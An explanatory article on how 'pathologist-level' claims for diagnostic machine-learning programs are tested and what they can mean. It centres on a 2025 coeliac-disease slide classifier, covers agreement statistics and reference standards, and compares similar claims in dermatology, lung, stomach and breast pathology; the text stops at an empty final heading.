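# "Pathologist-level" performance claims for diagnostic machine learning: what they mean and how they are tested

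## How pathologists and slide-reading programs reach a diagnosis

Pathologists are doctors trained to identify disease by examining tissue and cells. Traditionally, they look at thin slices of tissue on glass slides through a microscope. The first scanners that could photograph an entire slide date from around 1999 (Bera, Schalper and colleagues, 2019, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*). In April 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration approved one of them, the Philips IntelliSite, for diagnostic use. *Computational pathology* (Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2024) describes this approval as a turning point for the field.

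A whole-slide image is a digital scan of an entire slide. Pathologists can view it on a screen, and developers can use it to train machine learning programs, which derive their rules from labelled examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Papers and press releases often report that these programs diagnose disease as well as a pathologist does. *Machine Learning Achieves Pathologist-Level Coeliac Disease Diagnosis* (Jaeckle, Denholm and colleagues, 2025) makes that claim for coeliac disease, an autoimmune disorder that affects about 1% of people. When people with the disease eat gluten, a protein in wheat, barley and rye, an immune reaction damages their small intestine.

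### From biopsy to sign-out diagnosis

A doctor who suspects coeliac disease usually begins with a blood test for antibodies against tissue transglutaminase, one of the body's own enzymes. If the test is positive, a specialist will often pass an endoscope (a thin, lighted tube) through the patient's mouth into the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, and pinch off several samples of its lining. *The 2026 British Society of Gastroenterology guidelines on the diagnosis and management* (Penny, Shiha and colleagues, 2026) recommend at least four samples from the second part of the duodenum and two from the bulb, the part nearest the stomach. The damage is patchy, so taking too few samples can miss it. The guidelines cite a US study of 132,352 patients, in which doctors diagnosed coeliac disease in 1.8% of patients with four or more samples and in 0.7% of those with fewer. Some of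 that gap may exist because doctors took more samples when they already suspected the disease.

The pieces of tissue are often only a few millimetres across. They go into formalin, a chemical that stabilises the cells. Laboratory staff then record the specimen, replace the water in it with molten paraffin wax and set it in a wax block. They cut sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick from the block, lay them on glass and stain them. The routine stain combines two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). According to the National Cancer Institute's *Pathology Reports*, haematoxylin colours the contents of the cell nucleus a deep blue-purple, and eosin colours the surrounding structures orange, pink or red.

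The pathologist works through the slide as if following a decision tree, first identifying the tissue, then deciding whether disease is present, and then determining its type and degree. The pathologist then checks the remaining tissue for a second diagnosis. If the first look leaves doubt, the pathologist can order deeper sections from the same block, special stains, molecular tests or immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour one chosen protein. In the last step, according to Hosseini and colleagues, the pathologist combines the microscopic findings with the patient's clinical information in a written report. The diagnosis in that report is called the sign-out diagnosis, and the treating doctor acts on it.

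### Coeliac disease under the microscope

Finger-like projections called villi cover the lining of a healthy duodenum and increase the surface for absorbing food. New lining cells form in the crypts, which are pits between the bases of the villi. Most cells in the surface layer are enterocytes, which absorb nutrients, but a few are intraepithelial lymphocytes, immune cells that have moved into the layer. According to *Histopathology of Celiac Disease*, a set of position statements by Italian specialists (Villanacci, Ciacci and colleagues, 2020), healthy villi are more than three times as long as the crypts are deep, and healthy tissue has fewer than 25 intraepithelial lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes.

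All four structures change in coeliac disease. The lymphocytes increase in number, the crypts lengthen (crypt hyperplasia), and the villi shorten and sometimes disappear (villous atrophy). *Intraepithelial lymphocytes, scores, mimickers and challenges in diagnosing gluten-sensitive enteropathy (celiac disease)* reports that the enterocytes flatten, develop small internal cavities and lose their brush border, the fringe of tiny projections on their outer surface. An advanced case is hard to mistake. *Recurrent Projectile Vomiting as the Sole Presenting Feature of Coeliac Disease*, a report on a 13-year-old girl, records villi shorter than the crypts and more than 45 lymphocytes per 100 enterocytes.

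Many pathologists grade these changes on the Marsh scale. Stage 0 is normal tissue. Stage 1 means extra lymphocytes alone, stage 2 adds crypt hyperplasia, and stage 3 means villous atrophy, which a later revision of the scale divides into partial, subtotal and total. Al-Toma, Branchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *European Society for the Study of Coeliac Disease (ESsCD) 2025 updated guidelines* that the stages impose steps on a continuous process. Pathologists disagree most about the mild end of the scale.

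Diagnosis is difficult partly because a slide shows a flat cut through a three-dimensional surface, so a villus cut at a slant can look shorter than it is. Penny and colleagues therefore want to see at least three to five neighbouring villi from base to tip. In the duodenal bulb, glands beneath the surface make even healthy villi shorter.

Infection with *Helicobacter pylori* or the parasite *Giardia*, several drugs and a range of autoimmune disorders can also raise the lymphocyte count while leaving the villi intact. An immunostain for CD3, a protein on T lymphocytes, does not distinguish between these causes, but it makes the cells easier to count, so Al-Toma and colleagues regard it as more precise than H&E for borderline slides.

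To diagnose coeliac disease, doctors need evidence from outside the slide. Under both the British and the European guidelines, positive antibodies together with Marsh stage 2 or 3 establish the diagnosis. Stage 1 with negative antibodies does not, and the doctor should look for another cause. A genetic test can help in unclear cases, since more than 99% of patients carry the gene variant DQ2 or DQ8, and having neither makes the disease very unlikely. Penny and colleagues cite a study in which specialists agreed more often once they had seen antibody and haemoglobin levels alongside the slides. In another study they cite, review by a gastrointestinal pathologist raised the number of coeliac diagnoses by 20%.

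Villanacci and colleagues advise pathologists to leave the term "celiac disease" out of the tissue report and describe the damage instead, because the diagnosis depends on clinical, blood and tissue findings together. British practice is less strict, and Penny and colleagues ask for a comment on whether the changes are associated with the disease. Some adults now receive the diagnosis without a biopsy. Both guidelines allow this when antibodies reach ten times the upper limit of normal, though Al-Toma and colleagues restrict it to patients under 45 and require a second blood sample. If this route were widely used, a larger share of the patients whose biopsies pathologists examine would have less decisive blood results.

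### How a program reads a slide

Scanning itself seems to lose little information. Bera and colleagues describe a comparison in which 16 pathologists diagnosed specimens from 1,992 patients. Major disagreements with the reference diagnosis occurred in 4.9% of cases on screen and 4.6% under the microscope.

The size of the scan is a bigger obstacle. Abels, Pantanowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance*, note that clinical images commonly exceed 50,000 by 50,000 pixels and can take up 0.5 to 4 gigabytes each. Denholm, Schreiber and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple-instance-learning-based detection of coeliac disease in histological whole-slide images*, repeat the estimate that 470 whole-slide images contain roughly as many pixels as all of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than 14 million photographs.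 This makes it very hard to train a network on entire slides at full resolution, so developers cut the slides into small squares, or patches.

The 2025 coeliac program follows this pattern. It first separates tissue from blank glass and from distractions such as pen marks, then divides the tissue into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel covers about one thousandth of a millimetre, so each patch is about a quarter of a millimetre wide. Neighbouring patches overlap by half. Individual cells remain visible at this magnification, and the image has one-sixteenth as many pixels as at the highest setting. Because stains vary between laboratories and scanners render colour differently, the program also adjusts every patch towards a common colour range, a step called stain normalisation.

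Next, a convolutional neural network gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for patches that look more like coeliac disease. The network passes each patch through successive layers of filters. Early layers pick out edges and curves, and later ones combine these into larger structures. Training determines what the filters detect, without anyone defining a villus or a lymphocyte.

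The hospital's diagnosis applies to the whole slide, but many patches from a coeliac slide look normal, so labelling every patch "coeliac" would train the network on wrong examples. Jaeckle and colleagues used multiple-instance learning, a way of training on patches when only the slide has a label. At each step they drew 100 patches at random from one slide. If the slide was normal or showed some other condition, all 100 counted as negative examples. If it was a coeliac slide, only the 20 patches that the network currently scored highest counted as positive, and the other 80 were left out of that step. The selection of patches gets better as the network improves.

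The program averages the scores of all the patches on a new slide and diagnoses coeliac disease if the average is above a threshold. The threshold can be far from 0.5. Denholm and colleagues' 2022 program required an average coeliac score above 0.096, and such a low threshold makes sense if much of the tissue on a diseased slide looks healthy. Jaeckle and colleagues trained five such models on different portions of their data, gave each its own threshold and took the majority vote as the final diagnosis.

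The program works from a single scan, without antibody results. It cannot order a CD3 stain, a deeper section or a second opinion.

### Scoring the answers

A reference standard is the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct when they score a program or a person. Machine learning papers often call it ground truth. In the coeliac study, it was mostly the hospital's sign-out diagnosis, which can be wrong.

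Jaeckle and colleagues tested their program on 644 scans from a hospital in Edinburgh that had supplied no training data. Of these, 88 had a diagnosis of coeliac disease and 556 did not (525 were normal and 31 showed something else). The reported sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 97.8% correspond to the following counts.

| | Reference standard: coeliac | Reference standard: not coeliac | Total |
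|---|---|---|---|
| Program: coeliac | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Program: not coeliac | 4 | 544 | 548 |
| Total | 88 | 556 | 644 |

Five common measures follow from these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program calls diseased: 84 / 88 = 95.5%.
- Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it calls disease-free: 544 / 556 = 97.8%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right: (84 + 544) / 644 = 97.5%.
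- Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are right: 84 / 96 = 87.5%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative calls that are right: 544 / 548 = 99.3%.

Accuracy can overstate how well a program detects disease when most cases are negative. A program that labelled every Edinburgh scan "not coeliac" would be right on 556 of 644 scans (86.3%) but would miss every case of the disease.

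The predictive values depend on how common the disease is. About 14% of the Edinburgh scans were coeliac, compared with 1.8% of patients with enough samples in the US biopsy study. Among 1,000 such patients, the program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would correctly flag about 17 of the 18 with the disease, but it would also flag about 21 of the 982 without it. Its positive predictive value would fall from 87.5% to about 45%.

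Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more diseased slides but also raises more false alarms. Jaeckle and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between the true-positive rate (sensitivity) and the false-positive rate (the share of disease-free slides that the program calls diseased) on slides held back from training. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased slide scores higher than a randomly chosen disease-free one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. The coeliac program's AUC on the Edinburgh scans was above 0.99. A high AUC means that a good threshold exists for those slides, but the threshold the developers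 chose may not suit another hospital.

These measures all compare answers with a reference standard. Inter-observer agreement compares two readers with each other, and the simplest version is the share of slides on which they give the same diagnosis. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

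The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on the mix of diagnoses. Suppose two pathologists read 100 slides, each calls 50 coeliac, and they agree on 90. By chance, both would say "coeliac" on a quarter of the slides (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say "not coeliac" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Now suppose each calls only 10 slides coeliac and they again agree on 90. Chance agreement rises to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

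Published figures for agreement between pathologists on coeliac disease vary a good deal. The four pathologists in the 2025 study agreed on 90.3% of slides on average, with a kappa of 0.81. Penny and colleagues cite a study in which 13 gastrointestinal pathologists read 100 slides, with average agreement of 73% and a kappa of 0.59. They call this level of agreement only moderate.

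## What "pathologist-level" can mean, and how one such claim was made

The claim of pathologist-level performance in the title of the 2025 coeliac study is based on a comparison of 30 slides. Jaeckle and colleagues trained their program on 3,383 scans, then tested how often it reproduced the hospital's own diagnoses on another 644. They had pathologists re-read only 30 of those 644 for comparison.

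### Training and testing the coeliac program

Jaeckle and colleagues explain that earlier coeliac programs were more limited. The developers of one 2019 program treated every patch of a coeliac slide as diseased and did not test it on slides from an outside source. Another group worked with 162 slides from only 34 patients. A third used slides stained for CD3, which laboratories do not routinely prepare for these biopsies. The Cambridge group built its own 2022 program on clear cases of coeliac disease and clearly normal tissue, but hospitals also receive borderline slides and slides with other diseases.

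For the 2025 program, the group collected a mix closer to ordinary practice, using five types of scanner.

| Hospital | Coeliac | Normal | Other diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addenbrooke's (training) | 73 | 779 | 256 | 1,108 |
| Heartlands (training) | 590 | 518 | 209 | 1,317 |
| North Tees (training) | 21 | 246 | 32 | 299 |
| Glasgow (training) | 72 | 540 | 47 | 659 |
| All training scans | 756 | 2,083 | 544 | 3,383 |
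| Edinburgh (test) | 88 | 525 | 31 | 644 |

Heartlands supplied 590 of the 756 coeliac scans used in training. About 45% of its scans were coeliac, compared with 8% at the other three training hospitals combined. A network could therefore improve its training results by learning to recognise the look of a Heartlands slide, without learning anything about villi. Stain normalisation makes this shortcut harder to learn. The Edinburgh test also checks for it, since recognising Heartlands slides would not help there.

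Jaeckle and colleagues started from ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. At each step, they drew 100 patches from a coeliac slide and used the 20 highest-scoring ones as positive examples. Nobody checked whether these patches showed damage, so many of the choices are likely to be wrong early in training. Training on normal slides gradually corrects these errors. Every patch from a normal slide counts as negative, so the network learns to give low scores to anything that also appears in healthy tissue. The patches that still score highly on coeliac slides are then mostly ones with features that healthy slides lack.

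Choosing 20 assumes that at least about a fifth of the patches on a coeliac slide look abnormal. If far fewer did, the method would keep labelling healthy patches as diseased. The group chose its multiple-instance settings after testing alternatives.

The group divided the 3,383 scans into five portions, then trained each of the five models on four portions and checked it on the remaining one. Scans from the same block of tissue stayed in the same portion, so that no model was checked on tissue nearly identical to what it had been trained on. On the held-back portions, the models averaged 96.8% accuracy, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 97.2%.

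Accuracy did not fall on the Edinburgh scans, where it was 97.5%. But Edinburgh used the same type of scanner as Glasgow, and only 5% of its scans showed a condition other than coeliac disease, compared with 16% of the training scans.

Jaeckle and colleagues also broke the results down by age, sex and hospital. Performance stayed above 94% in every group except Edinburgh patients aged 10 to 19, who contributed only 29 scans. They describe the model as unbiased on this basis. None of the scans with a recorded age came from a child under ten, so the study provides little evidence about younger children.

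### The comparison with four pathologists

For the comparison, Jaeckle and colleagues chose ten normal slides, ten coeliac slides and ten with other diagnoses from the Edinburgh set. Four specialist pathologists read them in an online image viewer. The researchers then merged "normal" and "other" into a single "not coeliac" group, which left two possible answers per slide.

Four pathologists make six pairs, and pairing the program with each of them makes four more. The researchers calculated agreement and Cohen's kappa for every pair and averaged the results.

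| | Pairs | Mean agreement | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist with pathologist | 6 | 0.903 | 0.81 |
| Program with pathologist | 4 | 0.905 | 0.813 |

In both rows, the two readers agreed on about 27 of the 30 slides. The averages differ by 0.002, which is less than a tenth of one slide. A t-test on the agreement figures gave a p-value of 0.965, and Jaeckle and colleagues call the two kinds of agreement "statistically indistinguishable". However, a test on so small a sample could miss a real difference.

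The researchers say the main known limitation is the accuracy of their labels, because pathologists disagree about coeliac disease more often than about many other conditions. They meant the comparison with four pathologists to offset this, but acknowledge that it covers only 30 cases and is also an imperfect standard. They also counted each scan as a separate case even when several came from one patient, so the 644 scans may represent fewer than 644 people.

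### From "pathologist-level" to "outperforms"

In the paper's abstract, Jaeckle and colleagues already write that the program's Edinburgh results show "the potential to outperform pathologists". They also estimate that pathologists agree with one another on coeliac disease no more than 80% of the time. That figure and the program's 97.5% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the program did better than pathologists.

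The 97.5% is how often the program agreed with one hospital's diagnoses, on a set in which four-fifths of the scans were normal. The 80% describes agreement between pathologists on other slides. In the group's earlier study, described in the University of Cambridge's press release *Using AI to diagnose coeliac disease* (2025), pathologists read 100 slides and disagreed on more than one in five. They could also answer "indeterminate", and this third option gave them more ways to disagree. The program's apparent lead disappeared when it and the pathologists read the same 30 slides and the researchers sorted every answer into the same two groups.

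The wording became stronger outside the journal. The press release, issued on the day of publication, said that AI "is as good as pathologists at diagnosing coeliac disease". In it, Florian Jaeckle called the study the first to show AI diagnosing the disease as accurately as an experienced pathologist. The Guardian covered the work the same day. The University of Edinburgh's web notice *A Journal Article is reported on in The Guardian, 27th March 2025* summarises the report as finding the algorithm "just as effective as a pathologist" and much quicker.

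Less than three weeks later, the trade magazine *The Pathologist* published an interview with Jaeckle under a stronger headline, Bristow's *AI Outperforms Pathologists in Celiac Disease Diagnosis* (2025). Jaeckle is more modest in the interview, describing the program's accuracy as "on par with experienced professionals" and expecting pathologists to use it at first as a decision-support aid. In the longer term, the group wants to add tools that filter out some of the normal biopsies, so that pathologists can start with abnormal and ambiguous ones.

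Some of the researchers have a commercial interest in the result. The Cambridge press release discloses that Jaeckle and Elizabeth Soilleux, the senior author, founded Lyzeum Ltd to sell the algorithm, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. In a notice titled *Journal Article Submitted for Publication*, University of Edinburgh staff attribute the paper's submission to "our collaborators at Lyzeum Ltd". Public and charitable bodies, including Coeliac UK and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, funded the research. The commercial interest is a good reason to want a test by people with no stake in the product, though it does not make the figures wrong.

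In May 2025, the group was planning to follow the study with a test of the algorithm on a larger clinical dataset. It hoped to begin the regulatory process early in 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use LLMs to automate and optimise scientific workflows?* (2025).

### Five claims in one phrase

"Pathologist-level" can stand for at least five different claims:

1. Equal accuracy: on average, the program is right as often as pathologists are, judged against the same reference standard.
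2. Equal agreement: the program's diagnoses match a pathologist's as often as two pathologists' diagnoses match each other.
3. Interchangeability: a hospital could replace one of its readers with the program and nothing would change.
4. Equality with the best: the program does as well as the leading specialists in the disease.
5. The whole job: the program can do everything that a pathologist does with a specimen.

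The 30-slide comparison tested whether pathologists agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other. The press release and the interview presented the result as equal accuracy, which needs different evidence. The four pathologists did not read all 644 Edinburgh scans, so there is no human figure to compare with the program's 97.5%.

A small example shows how far agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose two pathologists, A and B, and a program each label the same 100 slides "coeliac" or "not coeliac", and later evidence establishes the correct diagnosis for every slide.

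| Slides | Pathologist A | Pathologist B | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 11–20 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 21–30 | right | right | wrong |
| 31–100 | right | right | right |

A and B give the same answer on slides 21 to 100, so they agree on 80%. The program also agrees with A on 80%, because they give the same answer on slides 31 to 100 and on slides 1 to 10, where both are wrong. The program and B agree on 80% too. The program therefore passes the test of equal agreement, even though it is right on only 70 slides and each pathologist is right on 90.

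This program repeats every mistake that either pathologist makes and adds ten of its own. Real programs are unlikely to be so extreme, but developers often train them on pathologists' diagnoses, so they can reproduce pathologists' systematic errors. A shared mistake raises agreement just as much as a shared correct answer.

Agreement can also make a program look worse than it is. If A and B gave the same wrong answer on ten slides and the right answer on the rest, they would agree on all 100. A program that made no mistakes would agree with each of them on only 90, so it would fail the test of equal agreement even though it was more accurate than either.

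Interchangeability is a stronger claim than equal agreement, as the table shows. Suppose a hospital has A and B read every slide and a third pathologist settle their disagreements. The third pathologist receives 20 slides, including every one that A or B got wrong. If the hospital replaces B with the program, the third pathologist still receives 20 slides, so the change might go unnoticed. But A and the program make the same mistake on slides 1 to 10, so the hospital issues ten wrong diagnoses that it would have caught with B.

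Equal accuracy does not make two readers interchangeable either. One reader might miss ten cases of coeliac disease, while another with the same accuracy diagnoses it in ten healthy people. The first reader's mistakes would leave patients untreated, and the second's would lead people to give up gluten unnecessarily.

A program that matches the average pathologist may still be less accurate than the best specialists. If three pathologists are right on 95%, 90% and 85% of slides, a program that is right on 90% equals their average, but a patient whose slide would have gone to the first pathologist is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis from the program. In coeliac disease, the difference between pathologists may be considerable, since review by a gastrointestinal pathologist can raise the number of diagnoses. The four readers in the 2025 study were specialists, but the study measured how often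 the program agreed with them and did not rank their accuracy.

The last claim, that a program can do the whole job, is the furthest from what any of these tests measure. The coeliac program only determines whether a scan shows coeliac disease. For the 31 Edinburgh scans with other diagnoses, the correct answer was "not coeliac", so the program could get them all right without identifying any of those conditions. If a patient had a *Giardia* infection, the test would count "not coeliac" as correct, but a pathologist who reported only that would have missed a treatable disease.

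In the Cambridge press release, Liz Cox, an 80-year-old patient, recalls a biopsy at Addenbrooke's Hospital about 20 years earlier that confirmed coeliac disease and also revealed pre-cancerous cells. Even a perfect coeliac detector would have identified only the coeliac disease.

Pathologists also work on specimens before and after they read the slide. They or their colleagues examine larger specimens by eye, measure the extent of disease and choose which pieces to process. Hosseini and colleagues surveyed more than 700 papers and found very few on the steps before or after slide reading, although many errors can occur there. They also found that pathologists had validated very few of the tools in a clinical setting.

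### Earlier uses of the phrase

A well-known precedent for such claims is the dermatology paper *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017). It describes a network developed with 129,450 images of skin conditions and compares it with at least 21 dermatologists on two tasks, telling common skin cancers from harmless growths called seborrhoeic keratoses and telling melanomas from ordinary moles. The second task was tested with normal photographs and again with images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. For each image, the dermatologists chose either to biopsy or treat the growth or to reassure the patient.

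This was a test of equal accuracy, and the reference standard was a biopsy of each growth rather than another dermatologist's opinion. Esteva and colleagues plotted each dermatologist's sensitivity and specificity on the same graph as the network's curve. Most dermatologists fell below the curve, meaning that the network would have done better than them at some threshold. Some did not, so the result does not show that the network equalled the best dermatologists.

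The same network did much less well on a broader task, sorting images into nine groups of disease, and so did the doctors. Its accuracy was 55.4%, compared with 53.3% and 55.0% for two dermatologists. A program could therefore be "dermatologist-level" and still be wrong almost half the time. Esteva and colleagues considered this part of the study inconclusive because biopsies had not confirmed all of the labels. They also acknowledged that dermatologists use more than an isolated image to diagnose, and called for tests in ordinary clinical settings.

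Other groups soon published dermatologist-level results. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* lists several. It also notes that outsiders could not reproduce the original result, because Esteva and colleagues had not released their training or test images and had not used a public benchmark.

*Pathologist-level Classification of Histologic Patterns on Resected Lung Adenocarcinoma Slides* (Wei, Tafe and colleagues, 2019) used "pathologist-level" to mean that a model agreed with pathologists about as well as they agreed with each other. Lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, grows in five main patterns, and the dominant pattern affects the patient's outlook. Many tumours contain several patterns, and the borders between them are a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues therefore held that there was no ground truth for measuring accuracy,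 and they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa instead.

Three pathologists and the program each named the dominant pattern on 143 slides. The pathologists agreed with one another on 62.7% of slides, and the program agreed with them on 66.6%. The program's kappa was 0.525. The pathologists' kappa was slightly lower (0.485 in the abstract, 0.479 in the results table), but the confidence intervals overlap.

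Two features of the study made the standard easier to reach. The pathologists often disagreed, so the program could match their rate of agreement with one another while differing from each of them on a third of the slides. The same three pathologists had also labelled the training images, so the program may have learned their habits, and pathologists from elsewhere might have agreed with it less. All the slides came from one medical centre in New Hampshire, which Wei and colleagues name as a limitation.

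Jaeckle and colleagues cite another "pathologist-level" paper from 2019. In it, the developers of a bladder cancer program reported that the program matched 17 pathologists and that its diagnoses were interpretable.

"Clinical-grade", a related label from the same year, emphasizes usefulness in a hospital. *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019) used 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients, covering prostate cancer, basal cell carcinoma (a skin cancer), and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in the armpit. The group kept slides with folds, air bubbles or blurred areas because pathologists have to deal with those too. On the test slides, the AUC was 0.991 for prostate cancer, 0.988 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.966 for breast cancer.

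Campanella and colleagues wanted to define "clinical-grade" formally, by measuring how much work the program could save a pathologist. They calculated that pathologists could leave 65–75% of slides unread and still catch every cancer. This is a claim about sorting slides, and it could be true of a program that doesn't equal a pathologist in any of the five senses. For example, many of the remaining slides might be false alarms that pathologists would have to rule out.

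Campanella and colleagues also used multiple-instance learning, but with a different assumption about the disease. A prostate cancer can occupy less than 1% of the tissue on a slide, so requiring 20 positive patches out of 100 random ones would make little sense. They instead scored all the patches on a slide and trained on the most suspicious. In the simplest version, one positive patch made the whole slide positive. A single misread patch could then cause a false alarm, so they added a second network that combined information from the most suspicious patches.

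They concluded that good performance generally required at least 10,000 slides. The coeliac group reached an AUC above 0.99 with about a third as many. One likely reason is that coeliac damage tends to cover more of a slide than a small tumour does, so each slide gives the network more examples to learn from.

One program for stomach biopsies failed the agreement test. *Artificial Intelligence for Tumor Tissue Detection in Stomach Cancer* (Karnaukhov, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained on 970 slides from a Moscow hospital. Specialists had marked about 90% of the tissue area by hand and sorted it into more than 20 categories, which provides far more guidance than a single label per slide. The researchers then tested the program on 250 further patients from the same hospital and compared its diagnoses with those of an expert panel.

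| Study and task | Kappa between pathologists | Kappa between program and pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: dominant lung cancer pattern | 0.479 | 0.525 |
| Jaeckle and colleagues: coeliac disease or not | 0.81 | 0.813 |
| Karnaukhov and colleagues: invasive stomach cancer or not | 0.934 | 0.581 |
| Karnaukhov and colleagues: malignant or benign stomach tissue | 0.976 | 0.656 |

The stomach program's kappa of 0.581 is higher than the lung program's 0.525, yet only the lung program met the standard of equal agreement. The tasks differ, so the two kappas are not directly comparable, but the contrast shows how much the label "pathologist-level" depends on which pathologists are in the comparison. The more they agree with each other, the more a program must agree with them to meet the standard, so modest agreement can be enough when pathologists often disagree.

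The human figures in the stomach study are probably too high. They come from comparing the original hospital reports with the panel's diagnoses, which were not fully independent of those reports. An auditor first compared each scan with the original report, and two experts then independently re-read only selected scans. The panel changed the diagnosis in 11 of the 250 cases. Fully independent readings would probably have produced more disagreement, but the disagreement would have to be much greater to bring the pathologists down to the program's level.

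In inflamed tissue, the program labelled regenerating glands as cancer, an error that Karnaukhov and colleagues say a pathologist shown only the same small square might also make. To limit false alarms, they set the program to ignore isolated patches that looked like tumour, so it could miss very small cancers. They concluded that it could assist pathologists but not replace them, and proposed running it alongside the pathologist and sending cases where they disagreed to a more experienced colleague.

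## What counts as the right answer

In the Moscow stomach study, an expert panel changed the diagnosis in 11 of 250 cases. A program that agreed with the original report in those 11 cases would be marked right on all of them if the original reports were the reference standard, but wrong on all of them if the panel's diagnoses were.

Researchers usually choose among five kinds of reference standard. They can take the sign-out diagnosis from the hospital's files, count the votes of several readers, ask a panel to discuss the slides, add evidence from other tests, or wait to see what happens to the patient. Cost and effort generally rise in that order, but even the most expensive standards contain some errors.

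### One pathologist's report

Using the sign-out diagnosis takes almost no extra work because the hospital already has it. This let Jaeckle and colleagues work with more than 4,000 labelled scans. The diagnosis can also reflect evidence that isn't in the scan, such as special stains and blood results.

However, it often records one person's judgement on one day. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies six months after first reporting them. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding breast tissue. The figure was 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% for atypia, an abnormal growth of cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of it. The same paper cites a review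 of 4,950 breast biopsies before surgery, which found 403 discrepancies, or about 8%.

Jaeckle and colleagues partly addressed this problem. When a hospital's report was significantly uncertain, a specialist gastrointestinal pathologist reviewed the case together with the blood results and gave a firmer diagnosis if possible. Only a small subset of cases was reviewed, and a case with a confident but wrong report would have kept its wrong label.

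### How much pathologists disagree

In the study of 13 pathologists that Penny and colleagues cite, each pathologist read the same 100 duodenal biopsies twice. Of these, 40 were normal, 40 were coeliac and 20 were "indeterminate", meaning abnormal without a clear diagnosis. In the first round, the pathologists saw only the scans. In the second, the researchers gave the scans new code numbers and added each patient's levels of anti-tissue transglutaminase antibodies and haemoglobin, which is often low in people who absorb food poorly.

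Average agreement between two pathologists reading the same scan rose from 73% to 80% when both also had the blood results, and kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.67. They still disagreed on one biopsy in five, on average.

The 90% agreement among the four pathologists in the 2025 coeliac study is higher than this 80%, but that does not show that those four were more reliable. The two studies used different slides and required different kinds of answers.

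| | 13 pathologists, with blood results | Four pathologists, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2, after merging |
| Slides | 40 normal, 40 coeliac, 20 indeterminate | 10 normal, 10 coeliac, 10 other |
| Agreement expected by chance | about 0.36 | about 0.56 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.903 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The chance figures assume that each pathologist gives each answer as often as it occurs in the set. Chance agreement is then 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36 with three answers and (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.56 with two. Guessing alone would therefore raise agreement in the two-answer study by 20 percentage points relative to the three-answer study.

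Merging categories also removes real disagreements. Suppose two pathologists agree on 80 of 100 slides. Their 20 disagreements are between "normal" and "indeterminate" on 10 slides, "coeliac" and "indeterminate" on 8, and "normal" and "coeliac" on 2. If researchers merge "normal" and "indeterminate" into "not coeliac", agreement rises to 90% even though neither pathologist has changed a diagnosis.

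Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for merging diagnostic categories or for one set of slides containing more borderline cases than another. Such differences in study design probably explain some of the wide variation that Denholm and colleagues noted in published estimates of agreement on coeliac disease.

A much larger study, *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), measured disagreement about breast tissue. In it, 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 slides from a set of 240. The researchers compared the resulting 6,900 diagnoses with the consensus of three leading breast pathologists who had looked at the same slides.

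| Panel's diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 1,803 | 200 | 46 | 21 | 87% |
| Atypia | 719 | 990 | 353 | 8 | 48% |
| DCIS | 133 | 146 | 1,764 | 54 | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 3 | 0 | 23 | 637 | 96% |

Overall, the pathologists agreed with the panel on 75.3% of readings. They almost always recognised invasive cancer, but agreed on fewer than half of the atypia readings. About a third of the atypia readings were milder than the panel's, and 17% were more severe. A woman whose atypia is read as DCIS may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy, while one whose atypia is read as benign may miss extra monitoring.

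The result angered many pathologists. Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes their concern that the result seemed to suggest nearly a quarter of breast diagnoses might be wrong. The study doesn't support that conclusion, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately made atypia 30% of the test set, compared with 4–10% of breast biopsies in practice. Overall agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of cases. The pathologists in the study also had only one slide per case and could not order more stains or ask a colleague.

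The pathologists often knew when they needed help. They wanted a second opinion on 2,451 of the 6,900 readings, and agreed with the panel on 63% of those, compared with 82% of the rest. A hospital where pathologists consult each other would catch some of these errors before sign-out, but it would miss others, because the pathologists did not want a second opinion on every reading where they disagreed with the panel.

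### Votes and panels

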